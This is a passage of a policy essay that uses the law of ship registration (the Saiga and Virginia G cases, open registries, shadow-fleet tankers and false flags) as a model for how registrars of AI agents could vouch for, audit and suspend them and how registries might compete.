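The leading judgment on a missing link between a ship and its flag state is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). The *Saiga* was a tanker that supplied fuel to fishing boats off West Africa under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. A Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it, and its officers and crew were Ukrainian. Guinea arrested it in 1997 for alleged customs offences, and Saint Vincent brought a claim as the flag state.

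Guinea first argued that the ship had no nationality when it was arrested. Its provisional certificate had expired on 12 September, and Saint Vincent did not issue a permanent one until 28 November. Saint Vincent compared the certificate to a passport, whose holder keeps their nationality after it expires. The tribunal treated nationality as a question of fact. The ship's stern bore the name of Kingstown, its port of registry, and Saint Vincent had consistently acted as its flag state. Guinea had raised no doubts until October 1998, and the tribunal held that Guinea had not proved its case. An agent register would have to settle in advance whether registration continues after a credential expires, because software that checks credentials will normally reject an expired one at once, even if the registrar still lists the agent.

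Guinea's other objection was that a flag state cannot fulfil its duties unless it has jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. Without that jurisdiction, it argued, there was no genuine link, and Guinea did not have to recognise the flag. Saint Vincent replied that a local company represented the owner, and that classification societies surveyed the ship at least once a year on Saint Vincent's behalf.

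The tribunal found that Article 91 requires a link but does not settle whether other states may reject a flag for lack of one. It then noted that the 1956 draft had made the link a condition of recognition, but that the 1958 conference had dropped that clause and UNCLOS followed the 1958 text. Article 94(6) lets a state report poor supervision to the flag state, but the tribunal found nothing in Article 94 that would let the reporting state refuse to recognise the flag.

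The tribunal concluded that the link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. It rejected Guinea's argument by 18 votes to 2. It added, in a single sentence, that Guinea's evidence would not have shown that there was no link anyway. A state that doubts the link therefore has to prove that it is missing.

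Guinea also objected that Saint Vincent could not claim on behalf of foreigners, such as the Ukrainian crew. The tribunal answered that UNCLOS treats a ship as a unit, so everyone and everything involved in its operation is linked to the flag state. Crews come from many countries and cargoes have many owners, and making each person seek help from a different government would cause hardship. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that works through several sub-agents. One registrar could answer for all of them, so a supplier wouldn't have to work out which one placed an order.

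Churchill and Hedley accept that the drafting history can support the tribunal's conclusion on recognition, but they find its use of Article 94(6) weak. That provision limits what other states can do about poor supervision, which is a breach of Article 94. It doesn't follow that a breach of Article 91 has no consequences. They argue that the genuine link requirement serves no purpose unless breaching it has some consequence, and they suggest a milder one, that a state without a genuine link could not bring international claims on the ship's behalf. The *Saiga* judgment goes against that suggestion too, at least on its facts, since the tribunal let Saint Vincent's claim proceed.

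In 2014 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took the same line in the *Virginia G* case. Guinea-Bissau had confiscated a Panamanian tanker that was refuelling foreign fishing boats in its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. According to the tribunal's summary, it rejected Guinea-Bissau's argument that Panama could not bring a claim because it lacked a genuine link with the ship. The tribunal held that a state need not have such a link before granting a ship its nationality, but must control the ship once it has done so. A flag state can therefore register a ship first and show later that it can supervise it. This is convenient for registries, but it leaves other states to discover any failure of supervision at sea.

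### Unable or unwilling

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts that other states cannot challenge the registration itself and looks for a different consequence. The long argument over open registries was about whether flag states could control their ships. Lawyers once assumed that controlling distant ships required consulates, ports and a navy. A small state can now manage with a few offices in shipping centres, reputable classification societies to inspect its fleet, and a readiness to strike off bad ships. The Marshall Islands has a good reputation on this basis. Open registries hold more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, so a rule that treated them all as incapable would have created legal uncertainty for most of the industry.

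The newer problem is that some registries are unwilling to control their ships. They have knowingly sheltered tankers of the shadow fleet, the mostly old ships that hide their ownership, position or registration to evade sanctions or safety rules. The shipping journal Lloyd's List calls these registries "flags of deceit". As the comparison with territory suggested, exclusive jurisdiction comes with a duty of control. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a state that plainly refuses this duty can no longer use exclusive jurisdiction to stop other states from intervening when its ships endanger their rights.

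The only change would be that other states could also exercise jurisdiction over the ship. The ship would keep its nationality, so it would not become stateless, and the flag state would keep all its duties. A false flag is different because the named state never granted the ship its nationality, so there is no valid registration to respect.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal in *Saiga* conflated two questions, whether a registration is valid and whether other states must accept the exclusive jurisdiction that normally comes with it. On this reading, the judgment answers only the question of validity. El Salvador, which proposed deleting the clause, accepted that the conference could set general conditions for granting nationality, but thought the clause itself seemed to violate sovereignty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho infers that El Salvador was worried about registrations becoming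 invalid, and that the 1958 vote left open what other states might do about a flag state that exercised no control.

Churchill and Hedley's account of the same conference makes this harder to accept. Several governments objected to non-recognition itself, because of the friction it would cause and the uncertainty over boarding. The tribunal also found that evidence of poor control did not entitle a state under Article 94 to reject the flag. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho replies that Article 94 doesn't forbid rejecting it either. That may be right, and Judge Jessup of the International Court of Justice took a similar view in a separate opinion in 1970. But a navy that boarded a tanker on this theory would be relying on a contested reading of the leading case, and UNCLOS requires states to pay compensation for several kinds of unjustified boarding and seizure.

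Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites two historical cases as evidence that recognition used to depend on effective control. In the 1820s Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because Greece's authorities, "however willing", could not stop their attacks on British commerce. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag, arguing that a landlocked country could neither control nor protect its ships. But in both cases a great power judged a weaker country, and did so for its inability to exercise control, the test the article wants to abandon. France's reasoning did not last, since states accepted the flags of landlocked countries in 1919.

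A modern version could be just as selective. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho names the registries of Gabon, Comoros, Cameroon and the Cook Islands as possible current or past flags of deceit, and none of these states could easily retaliate against a large navy. A powerful state might find one of them unwilling while overlooking similar conduct by an ally, or might treat a refusal to enforce the powerful state's sanctions as proof of bad faith. The article guards against the sanctions problem by distinguishing a breach of Western sanctions from a breach of the law of the sea, but it proposes no neutral body to decide which has occurred.

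Even a government acting in good faith may not know what the private company running its registry is doing, and outsiders may be unable to tell its ignorance from consent. Its response to a warning is better evidence. Comoros took the power to issue certificates back from its private operators. Gabon's private operator appeared to carry on as before after the European Union and Britain sanctioned it in July 2025. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho therefore wants states to send reports under Article 94(6) first, and to raise the matter with diplomats and senior officials as well as the maritime administration. Many governments may cooperate because the business is worth so little to them. The Cook Islands expected only about NZ$66,000 a year from its registry.

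### What a registrar of agents should be able to do

An agent register could repeat the Commission's first attempt and restrict who may register, perhaps by accepting only agents with a local owner or a local server. Principals could easily satisfy either rule without giving the registrar any control. A foreign principal can form a local company, as the Spanish fishing firms did, or briefly rent space in a local data centre. A server rule would also exclude honest principals whose cloud host is abroad.

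A rule about the registrar would require it to be able to contact the principal, inspect the agent's records and suspend the agent. The nearest support in the literature is a proposal about ships. Opinio Juris proposes reading the genuine link as the flag state's capacity to supervise and audit the digital systems that increasingly steer ships, wherever the servers are. It argues that Article 94 requires effective jurisdiction even though some flag states may object that they cannot inspect servers in other countries. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must make adequate efforts but need not guarantee the outcome.

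For an agent registrar this answer is incomplete, because a duty to audit a foreign server doesn't give the registrar access to it. The registrar would do better to make the principal agree to supply records as a condition of registration, and to suspend the agent if they don't arrive. A principal in another country could ignore a court order more easily than the loss of a registration its agent needs to trade.

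Although the 1986 convention failed, it is useful because its practical provisions resemble what an agent registrar would need. The tests in the table are inferred from those provisions.

| What the registrar must be able to do | Maritime counterpart | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the principal | A local representative who can accept legal papers | Send an urgent query without notice and time the reply |
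| Inspect the agent's records | Logbooks that the owner keeps and makes available for inspection | Ask for the full record of a transaction chosen at random |
| Suspend the agent | Removal from the register | Suspend a test agent and see whether gatekeepers refuse it |

The third test is the hardest to pass, because the registrar depends on others. A bank that checks credentials once a month would keep serving a suspended agent for weeks. Drake's identity registry would fail by design because nobody in it can revoke an identity, though it might still provide good evidence of which agent did what.

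Testing should come before the first registration. In *Virginia G*, control follows nationality, which is a poor model for software that can do damage within minutes of receiving a credential. Churchill and Hedley are stricter about ships than the tribunal is. They think a state that relies on its powers of supervision to show a genuine link should already have the means to supervise, including enough qualified staff, when it grants its nationality.

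A registrar can pass all three tests and still choose to do nothing, so the shift from asking whether it can act to asking whether it will act matters for agents too. A single inspection provides little evidence of willingness. A record of how the registrar handled complaints would provide more, and a digital register could easily keep one. Each report of a harmful agent could carry a date and a deadline, and the registrar could publish how many reports it investigated and how many agents it suspended. A run of unanswered reports would be easier to verify than a government's unwillingness to act.

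### When a registrar fails

Under *Saiga*, a state that finds poor supervision of a ship can report it to the flag state and wait for a response. That remedy would be too weak for agents. If a registrar kept vouching for an agent that was emptying customers' accounts, few people would expect a bank to keep accepting the agent's credentials while the registrar considered a complaint. The bank also isn't constrained by anything like a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. Private gatekeepers can generally refuse customers they don't trust, unless a law such as Warner's proposed access rules requires them to deal with registered agents.

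Rejecting every credential from a failed registrar would immediately cut off its principals' agents, though most of those principals may have done nothing wrong. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho distinguishes between a valid registration and the privileges that go with it. Gatekeepers could apply that distinction by no longer relying on the registrar's credentials, without treating its entries as void. The registrar would still have to preserve its records, which contain the information victims need most, and answer requests to identify a principal.

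Shipping already has some partial penalties of this kind. Churchill and Hedley cite the lawyers Oxman and Bantz as observing that newer rules tie particular rights to performing related duties. Under Article 228 of UNCLOS, for example, a flag state can normally have another country's pollution case against its ship suspended, but it loses that privilege if it has repeatedly disregarded its own duty to enforce the rules. Under a 1995 change to the rules on seafarers' training, other countries accept a state's certificates once the IMO has confirmed that the state meets the standards. An agent registrar with a poor record could similarly lose the power to vouch for agents that move large sums, but still be allowed to vouch for agents that make small purchases.

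Someone would have to make that decision, and they could make it selectively for commercial advantage. A large platform that runs its own registry could find fault with a rival's registry and shut out the rival's customers. Published criteria, a chance for the registrar to reply and an outside auditor would make this harder. The IMO has moved in that direction by auditing its member states' performance instead of deciding which ships they may register. Honest principals would also need time to transfer their agents to another registrar, though agents already causing harm would need to be suspended immediately.

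## Does free choice of registry lower standards?

Principals who can move their agents away from a failed registrar can also leave a strict one. Shipowners have long had this freedom. Critics call it registry shopping when an owner picks a registry because it is cheap or undemanding, and they fear that registries will keep lowering their requirements to attract ships.

### From Panama to most of the world's fleet

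Lawyers worried about foreign registration well before open registries became common. In the 1890s the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, proposed that each state register only ships that its own nationals owned and controlled. According to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, the proposal had no immediate effect. States continued to set their own conditions for registration, which later allowed Panama, Liberia and Honduras to attract foreign owners.

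Besides lower taxes and lighter rules, these flags offered lower crew costs. Some national registries require part of the crew to be citizens, whereas an open registry usually lets the owner hire seafarers wherever wages are lowest. The owner may also be able to stay anonymous.

Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two* gives an example of why that privacy matters. In June 2020, US customs officers in San Juan found 573 pounds of cocaine in containers aboard the *Kydon*, a ferry under the Bahamian flag. A few weeks later they found another 492 pounds on the same route. The ferry kept sailing, and nobody publicly pursued its owner. Drugs in a container don't prove that the shipowner knew about them, but investigators may struggle to find out because open registries often don't ask who ultimately owns a ship. Tono's organisation, Global Financial Integrity, campaigns against illicit finance and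 wants a worldwide register that links every ship's IMO number to a verified owner.

On 1 January 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million deadweight tons, those registered in Panama 350 million and those registered in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, the three registries had about 45 per cent of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons. Their ships tend to be large. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* reports that a year earlier they had 46.5 per cent of capacity but only 16.2 per cent of vessels.

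Most of the owners are in other countries. Greek companies own 397 million tons of shipping, more than those of any other country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag. China, the second-largest owner, has about 7,500 ships on its own register.

Most of the world's shipping capacity is under open registries, though estimates of their share differ. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts it above 70 per cent, while ISL, a German shipping research institute, gives 55 per cent for the ten largest. Part of the gap probably comes from Singapore and Hong Kong, which together have about 13 per cent of world capacity and which ISL doesn't appear to count as open.

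### Have standards fallen?

Critics see this growth as a race to the bottom. A registry earns fees from each ship it attracts, while the owner pays for the repairs and crew it requires. If one registry relaxes its rules, owners move to it, and the others have to relax theirs or lose business. The seafarers and coastal towns that suffer from a bad ship have no say in where it is registered.

Defenders of open registries argue that a flag's poor record hurts the shipowners who use it. Port inspectors check ships more closely when their flag has a poor record, so a few neglected ships can delay every other ship on the register. An owner with an expensive new ship therefore has reason to pay more for a flag that inspectors trust, and a large registry has reason to remove ships that damage its reputation. The Marshall Islands is the usual example of an open registry that has protected its reputation.

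A good test would compare ships of the same age, type and trade under open and national flags, and count their losses, detentions and complaints about pay and conditions. Raw detention rates can mislead because a registry full of old ships will probably have more detentions than one full of new ships, even if its surveyors are equally careful.

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, has a cruder scorecard that grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and ratification of safety and labour treaties. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one potential mark against it. China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore did equally well.

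This suggests that an open registry need not be a bad one, but it is weak evidence about life on board. A shipowners' association compiled the table, and a state can ratify a labour treaty without checking whether crews get paid. The result for the five largest registries also may not hold for the small ones.

Panama's recent history partly supports both sides. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama tightened its screening of new ships, improved its inspections and began to target high-risk ships before they reached ports in the Paris MoU, the inspection agreement that covers Europe and the North Atlantic. Panama regained its place on the agreement's White List of flags with good records, but lost about 5 per cent of its tonnage during the same period. Meanwhile, Liberia's fleet grew by 6.1 per cent in a year and Malta's by 7.6 per cent, according to ISL.

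Owners may have left Panama's registry to avoid the new checks, as the critics would predict, or Panama may have removed the worst ships itself as part of raising its standards. The totals don't show which explanation is right. Still, Panama kept about 15 per cent of the market, and the two registries that grew also do well in the shipowners' table, so the business doesn't seem to have gone to the least demanding flags.

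In January 2025 ten flags had 76.7 per cent of world shipping capacity. This concentration also suggests that most owners want more than the cheapest and laxest registration, since any small state could offer that. Reputation seems to restrain the large registries, but a small registry with few respectable customers has much less of a reputation to protect.

### Where the rejected tankers went

The shadow fleet grew after Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022. The insurer Allianz, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites, estimates that the fleet has about 600 tankers, roughly 17 per cent of the world's tanker fleet, and that they have been in more than 50 incidents. Governments that had imposed sanctions asked large open registries to remove these ships, and some did so or refused to accept them. The owners still needed flags, and smaller registries saw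 an opportunity to provide them.

Gabon's registry took so many of them that by 2024 it was growing faster by tonnage than any other. In 2018 Gabon had authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run the register. The European Union and Britain later sanctioned the company, with little apparent effect.

Private firms also run the well-regarded registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, so private operation is not necessarily the problem. The difference may be who is harmed by a bad decision. If an operator's income depends on the number of ships it signs up, it gains from each extra tanker, while a government thousands of miles away suffers the damage to its country's reputation. The operator of a large, established registry has more to lose, because a scandal could drive away thousands of good ships.

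Comoros no longer leaves certification to private operators. A ministry that signs the certificates can't blame a contractor for bad ones, but it still needs people who can judge whether a tanker is safe.

The Cook Islands may also have sheltered such ships, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho. Registry fees can look like easy income to a small state, because others, such as the shipowner, its insurer and people on the nearest coast, would bear most of the cost of an oil spill.

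A tanker struck off one register can keep sailing if its owner flag-hops, which means changing registries repeatedly to keep ahead of enforcement. Suppose a large open registry removes a tanker after the United States sanctions it, and the owner registers it in Gabon. If Gabon comes under pressure, the owner can try Comoros. Once Comoros takes back control of its certificates, the owner can look for another small registry or claim a flag that no state has granted. Each removal would look like a success for the registry that made it, but the tanker would still be carrying the same oil.

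The later stages of such a journey can be hard for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 an Italian naval team boarded the *Toa Payoh*, a tanker under EU sanctions, in international waters west of the island of Pantelleria. Schuler (2026) reports in *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* that the ship was sailing under the declared flag of Cameroon and that the team wanted to check whether it had a right to that flag. The master at first refused to cooperate.

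Competition among registries seems to have sorted ships between strict and lax flags more than it has lowered standards everywhere. Most of the industry can improve while the worst ships register under the flags least likely to enforce standards. Six hundred tankers are about 1 per cent of the world's roughly 62,000 ships above 1,000 gross tons, so they have little effect on industry averages. Averages would hide the same problem in an agent register, where a small number of agents might cause most of the harm.

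The United States has begun to consider penalizing ships that fly lax flags. In May 2025 its Federal Maritime Commission opened an investigation into whether foreign registries' practices, including fraudulent registration, harm American trade. Tono notes that the commission could charge ships up to $1 million a voyage, limit their visits to US ports or ban certain cargoes. A charge of that size would cancel any saving from a cheap registration, but only for owners who want to trade with the United States. Shadow-fleet tankers typically avoid ports where foreign officials could inspect them.

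### Buying a company for an algorithm

Companies can choose the jurisdiction whose law suits them, much as shipowners do. LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that this choice would let software obtain legal rights cheaply and escape any government that tried to stop it.

The argument builds on a technique that Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, devised. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws. If the law requires an LLC to have at least one member, the founder can set up two, make each a member of the other and withdraw from both. The program is still legally property, as a ship is, but it can now act through a company that owns things, signs contracts and goes to court.

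LoPucki calls the result an algorithmic entity and expects its greatest advantage to be in crime, because it has no human controller to arrest. Its founder could also choose almost any government's company law. A business can incorporate where it does no trade, operate nearly anywhere else, and remain subject to the company law of the place where it incorporated. Ships have a similar freedom, but they eventually have to enter a port to load or unload.

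Governments have a financial reason to offer lenient registration terms. Company fees and taxes supplied about 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki reasons that if companies don't want restrictions and can choose their regulator, a government that adds a restriction will lose sales to one that doesn't, and that this competition would end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

Companies can also move between jurisdictions easily. LoPucki checked the law in eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies move both in and out by at least one legal route. Only China and Japan allowed neither. LoPucki also writes that some jurisdictions will form a company in an hour for as little as $70 (quoted in Yampolskiy 2018, *Human Indignity*). An algorithm could therefore have copies in three countries, each with its own company, and a court order against one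 wouldn't affect the other two. A shipowner can change a ship's flag but can't operate the same ship in three places under three flags at once.

Governments would also struggle to discover which companies had nobody in charge. LoPucki cites an experiment by J. C. Sharman and colleagues, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman used a scanned driver's licence showing an old address to obtain a Nevada company and an account at a large American bank.

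This weakness would carry over to an agent register that accepts companies as principals. A supplier might trace an agent to a company and find that the company's registry has no record of who controls it. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their real owners, though LoPucki had thought it unlikely to do so. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

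### Is there really a race?

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) agrees that one permissive state would be enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal arrangements to the state that formed it. But Bayern points out that the company would still have to obey outside regulation, and that a state could bring a case to dissolve it. Legislatures could also rewrite their LLC laws. LoPucki doubts this would help, since founders could buy a company with the same features from another government.

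The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts wouldn't allow an LLC to continue with no members. Bayern answers that an LLC could have members who are powerless. For example, a founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. Requiring a human name for every registered agent could lead to the same problem, because the people named might be unable to switch the agent off.

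LoPucki and Bayern disagree less about outside regulation than their conclusions suggest. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for doing business there. Governments have mostly chosen not to use those powers to control how foreign companies run themselves. For agents, gatekeepers would largely make the equivalent choice, since they could accept any registrar's credential or ask what backing it has.

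Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, disputes that there is a race. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont passed special company laws to attract decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern themselves partly through code on a blockchain. Blaszczyk finds these laws less permissive than ordinary LLC law, which already lets founders arrange a company almost as they please. The three states therefore had little to offer that founders couldn't get elsewhere, and Blaszczyk expects them to fail to draw business from Delaware.

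That is reassuring only if the ordinary LLC is strict enough. Blaszczyk and LoPucki agree that company law has already removed most of its restrictions, but disagree about whether states can usefully compete to remove more. Agent registers are at an earlier stage. If the first popular one required very little, it might be hard for later ones to require more.

Blaszczyk also describes founders who don't incorporate because they believe no state could enforce its law against a DAO. Staying unincorporated has become riskier, since a court may treat the DAO as a partnership and hold its members personally liable. In 2023 the US commodities regulator won a default judgment against an unincorporated DAO called Ooki DAO. Principals could likewise leave an agent unregistered, so a strict registry would have to compete with that option as well as with lax registries.

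Arbel and colleagues want the law to create companies for AI agents to run. They don't expect the agents to set up a new company for every task, because each one would require a registration fee and some capital, and a business split into too many companies would be hard to run. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

This argument is persuasive for an ordinary business, but less so for a fraudster who needs a new name every week, because a $70 fee is trivial. A requirement to hold real capital would be a better deterrent, provided that founders couldn't avoid it by registering in another country. Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be quick to hold owners who misuse these companies personally liable, which would reduce the protection an owner gets from setting up an extra company.

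### Would principals move their agents?

Some AI companies already warn that strict rules would drive work abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes OpenAI's claim that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and Baidu's chatbot came out about six months late because it had to pass a security assessment. Baidu presumably accepted the delay because it wanted Chinese customers.

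The example is useful, but it concerns developers, who would have to move staff and arrange computing power to relocate a laboratory. Moving an agent's registration might take only a form and a fee, and the agent could stay on the same server and serve the same customers.

The EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a national authority's supervision, are a closer comparison. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that AI providers will exploit differences between the national schemes, so that some attract far more applicants than others. These schemes all operate under one EU law, and governments can coordinate through a shared board. Agent registrars on different continents would have no common rules or shared board unless governments or industry created them.

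### What a lax registration would really cost

In an invented example, a strict registry charges $10,000 a year, and its agents have a 1 per cent chance of losing access to banks and platforms. That access is worth $200,000 to the principal. A lax registry charges $500, but its agents have a 4 per cent chance of losing it.

The expected cost of each registration is its fee plus the value of access multiplied by the chance of losing it. The strict registry costs $10,000 plus $2,000, or $12,000. The lax one costs $500 plus $8,000, or $8,500, so a principal who cares only about money will choose it. The lax registry stops being cheaper when the chance of losing access reaches 5.75 per cent, since 5.75 per cent of $200,000 is $11,500, and the $500 fee brings the total to $12,000.

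The answer changes with the value of access, even if both fees and both chances of refusal stay the same.

| Value of access | Expected cost, strict registry | Expected cost, lax registry | Chance of refusal at which the lax registry stops being cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10,200 | $1,300 | 48.5% |
| $200,000 | $12,000 | $8,500 | 5.75% |
| $2,000,000 | $30,000 | $80,500 | 1.475% |

With these numbers, principals would switch to the strict registry once access was worth more than about $317,000. Two registries could coexist, one with the valuable agents and one with the rest, much as shipping has large registries that protect their reputations and small ones that don't. This could happen even if every principal were honest. A dishonest principal might have to use the less strict registry because the strict one would reject it, as the large ship registries rejected shadow-fleet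 tankers.

If the strict registry charged less for small agents, some honest principals who would otherwise drift to the lax one would stay. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach that could help. Registration would have tiers, and the basic tier would only give an agent a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. A principal could choose that tier for an agent that orders stationery and pay for closer checks on one that moves millions of dollars. Each agent's tier would have to be obvious to gatekeepers, because otherwise a principal could buy the cheapest tier and present it as the best.

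The calculation also assumes that losing access costs an agent $200,000. That would be wrong if its principal could register it elsewhere under a new name the same afternoon. Suppose the interruption costs only $5,000 in missed business. The lax registry then has an expected cost of $700 a year, against $10,050 for the strict one. Even if refusal were certain, the lax registry would cost only $5,500. Raising the chance of refusal would therefore achieve very little in this case, just as deregistering a tanker achieves little when another flag is available.

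To make refusals effective, registrars would have to share a record of which principals they had removed and why, and check it before accepting a new one. The record would have to identify the people who control each principal, because they could otherwise return under a new company, which can cost $70 to form. Registrars would also need a way to correct mistakes in the record, since a wrongly refused principal would otherwise be shut out of every registry.

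Whether competition raised or lowered standards would then depend mostly on the gatekeepers. If they accepted every registrar's credential on the same terms, a principal would gain nothing by choosing a strict registry, and cheap registries would win. A bank that has to refund fraudulent payments has a reason to tell registrars apart. A shopping platform that takes a commission on every sale and bears none of the losses has a reason to admit any agent with money to spend. It also has reason to worry that it can gain customers only from stricter platforms.

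Standards also depend on how registrars make their money. A registrar that is funded by fees and pays nothing when agents it registered cause harm has much the same incentives as the operator of Gabon's register. One remedy would be to make each registrar deposit money that victims could claim if it had failed to check a principal's identity. A registrar that charged $500 to register an agent would then have to weigh that fee against the risk of losing money from its deposit.

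## How are ship registrations faked, and could agents' be?

A deposit can discipline a registrar, but some shipowners avoid registrars altogether by sailing under a false flag, which means claiming a nationality that the named state never granted. The IMO first took up the problem in 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently.

Shipowners fake registrations in four main ways. They forge a real registry's certificate, get one from a registry that no state authorised, take over the identity of a scrapped ship, or broadcast false information about the ship. A defence against one of these may not stop the others, and the same would be true of defences against faked registrations for AI agents.

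### Forged certificates and invented registries

Cameroon has a real registry, and the number of ships under its flag rose by 126 per cent in the year to February 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*. Some of these ships belonged to the shadow fleet. Under pressure from abroad, Cameroon sent the IMO a growing list of ships that had lost its flag or were claiming it illegally. An inspector who saw a Cameroonian certificate at the time would have had to ask Cameroon whether it was valid, cancelled or forged. The IMO treats the use of a cancelled registration as fraud too.

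Other fraudsters invent the whole registry. They build convincing websites, issue certificates and pose as representatives of a government, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that Windward, a shipping data company, has counted 22 fraudulent registries. Some imitate a real registry, while others use the name of a state that has no international registry, such as Syria or Myanmar. One of the false registry names that tankers used most in early 2026 was the Netherlands Antilles, a Caribbean country that ceased to exist in 2010.

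Some fake registries attract more customers than others. Shipping Tribune reports that the Netherlands discovered two websites selling certificates for Sint Maarten, its territory in the Caribbean, and confirmed that 17 ships were flying the false flag. France found a website for a purported maritime administration of Matthew Island, an uninhabited volcano in the Pacific, but found no ships that had used it.

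Malawi has no coast and registers only vessels on its lakes and rivers. After it discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry and told Interpol, the number of ships falsely flying its flag fell from 27 in September 2025 to eight. Some of those ships may only have changed flags. Teige (2026), in *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID*, cites research that traced five tankers which had carried Russian oil under the false Malawian flag. They loaded in Russia again in February 2026 under new flags.

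Kyrgyzstan warned of fake registrations before anyone had found one in its name. The country is landlocked, but it joined the IMO in 2024 and has been planning an international ship registry. At the end of July 2026, its transport ministry told the IMO that it had authorised nobody to register or operate sea-going ships under the Kyrgyz flag. Kyrgyzstan had not yet registered any ships, and the public ship database Equasis listed none under its flag. An unfinished registry may be attractive to imitate, because outsiders expect it to exist but have no list of its ships to check.

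### The second life of the *Bow Clipper*

When a yard breaks up a ship, the ship's name, number and safety record stay on file. The Norwegian company Odfjell operated the tanker *Bow Clipper* for 30 years, with a mostly clean record, before a yard in Alang, India, dismantled it in 2025. Between April and June 2026, another ship using the tanker's identity was sailing through the Strait of Hormuz.

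The Maritime Executive's *Zombie Tankers Are Avoiding Detection in Port State Inspections* reports that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the tracking service TankerTrackers.com believe they have identified the ship as a Chinese-owned tanker that has been under US sanctions since 2023. Teige names it as the *Rich Starry*. Its capacity is only about 3 per cent less than the *Bow Clipper*'s, so the difference would not be obvious from the quayside.

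When Teige checked both ships' identification numbers in a commercial database, only the *Rich Starry*'s own number produced a sanctions match. A bank that checked only the number it received would have found no reason to refuse the ship. The *Rich Starry* had also falsely claimed Malawi's flag in April, so one owner can use more than one kind of fraud.

NRK found that other ships had taken the identities of at least ten scrapped ships with links to Norwegian companies. It also identified at least 17 ships that had used false identities during port inspections over three years. They went through 28 inspections, 20 in China and eight in Malaysia, and the inspectors detained none of them. These cases show that a stolen identity can go undetected in an inspection, sometimes more than once. They don't show how often inspectors catch such ships, because NRK was looking for ones that had escaped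 notice.

The harm extends beyond sanctions. Odfjell's chief executive, Harald Fotland, told NRK that seafarers might take a job on such a ship believing that Odfjell's pay, safety and insurance terms applied. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association plans to raise the matter with the IMO and wants Norway to do the same, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels*.

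### False signals

Large ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and course by radio. Other ships use the signals to avoid collisions, and tracking companies collect them to follow ships around the world. Crews can alter the data, and the IMO describes ships that change their identifying details or broadcast those of another ship.

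A ship can also broadcast a false position, for example to appear to be at anchor while it loads oil at a port under sanctions. Even if its registration were genuine and every entry on the register correct, the flag state would be wrong about where the ship had been. In the *Bow Clipper* case, the evidence concerns a false identity, and nobody has shown that the position was also false.

### How many ships fly false flags?

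In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee noted that 529 ships had falsely flown a country's flag. In November the IMO's database listed 587, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 member states had reported that others were using their flags without their knowledge or consent.

Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, calculates the rise as nearly 11 per cent, but the two figures may not be directly comparable. The Maritime Executive describes the 529 as a total for the year to April 2026, and elsewhere puts the IMO's list at 470 ships at the end of 2025, 550 at the end of March and 580 in August. On those figures the list grew by about a quarter, mostly in the first three months. Windward, which counts only tankers trading internationally, found that the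 number broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry fell slightly, from 290 in the first quarter to 275 in the second.

The true number is probably higher than 587, because the list depends on governments noticing and reporting false flags. Fewer than 14 per cent of the IMO's member states responded to a questionnaire on the subject, according to Lloyd's List's *Abuse of IMO vessel-numbering scheme and falsely flagged ships continues, committee hears*.

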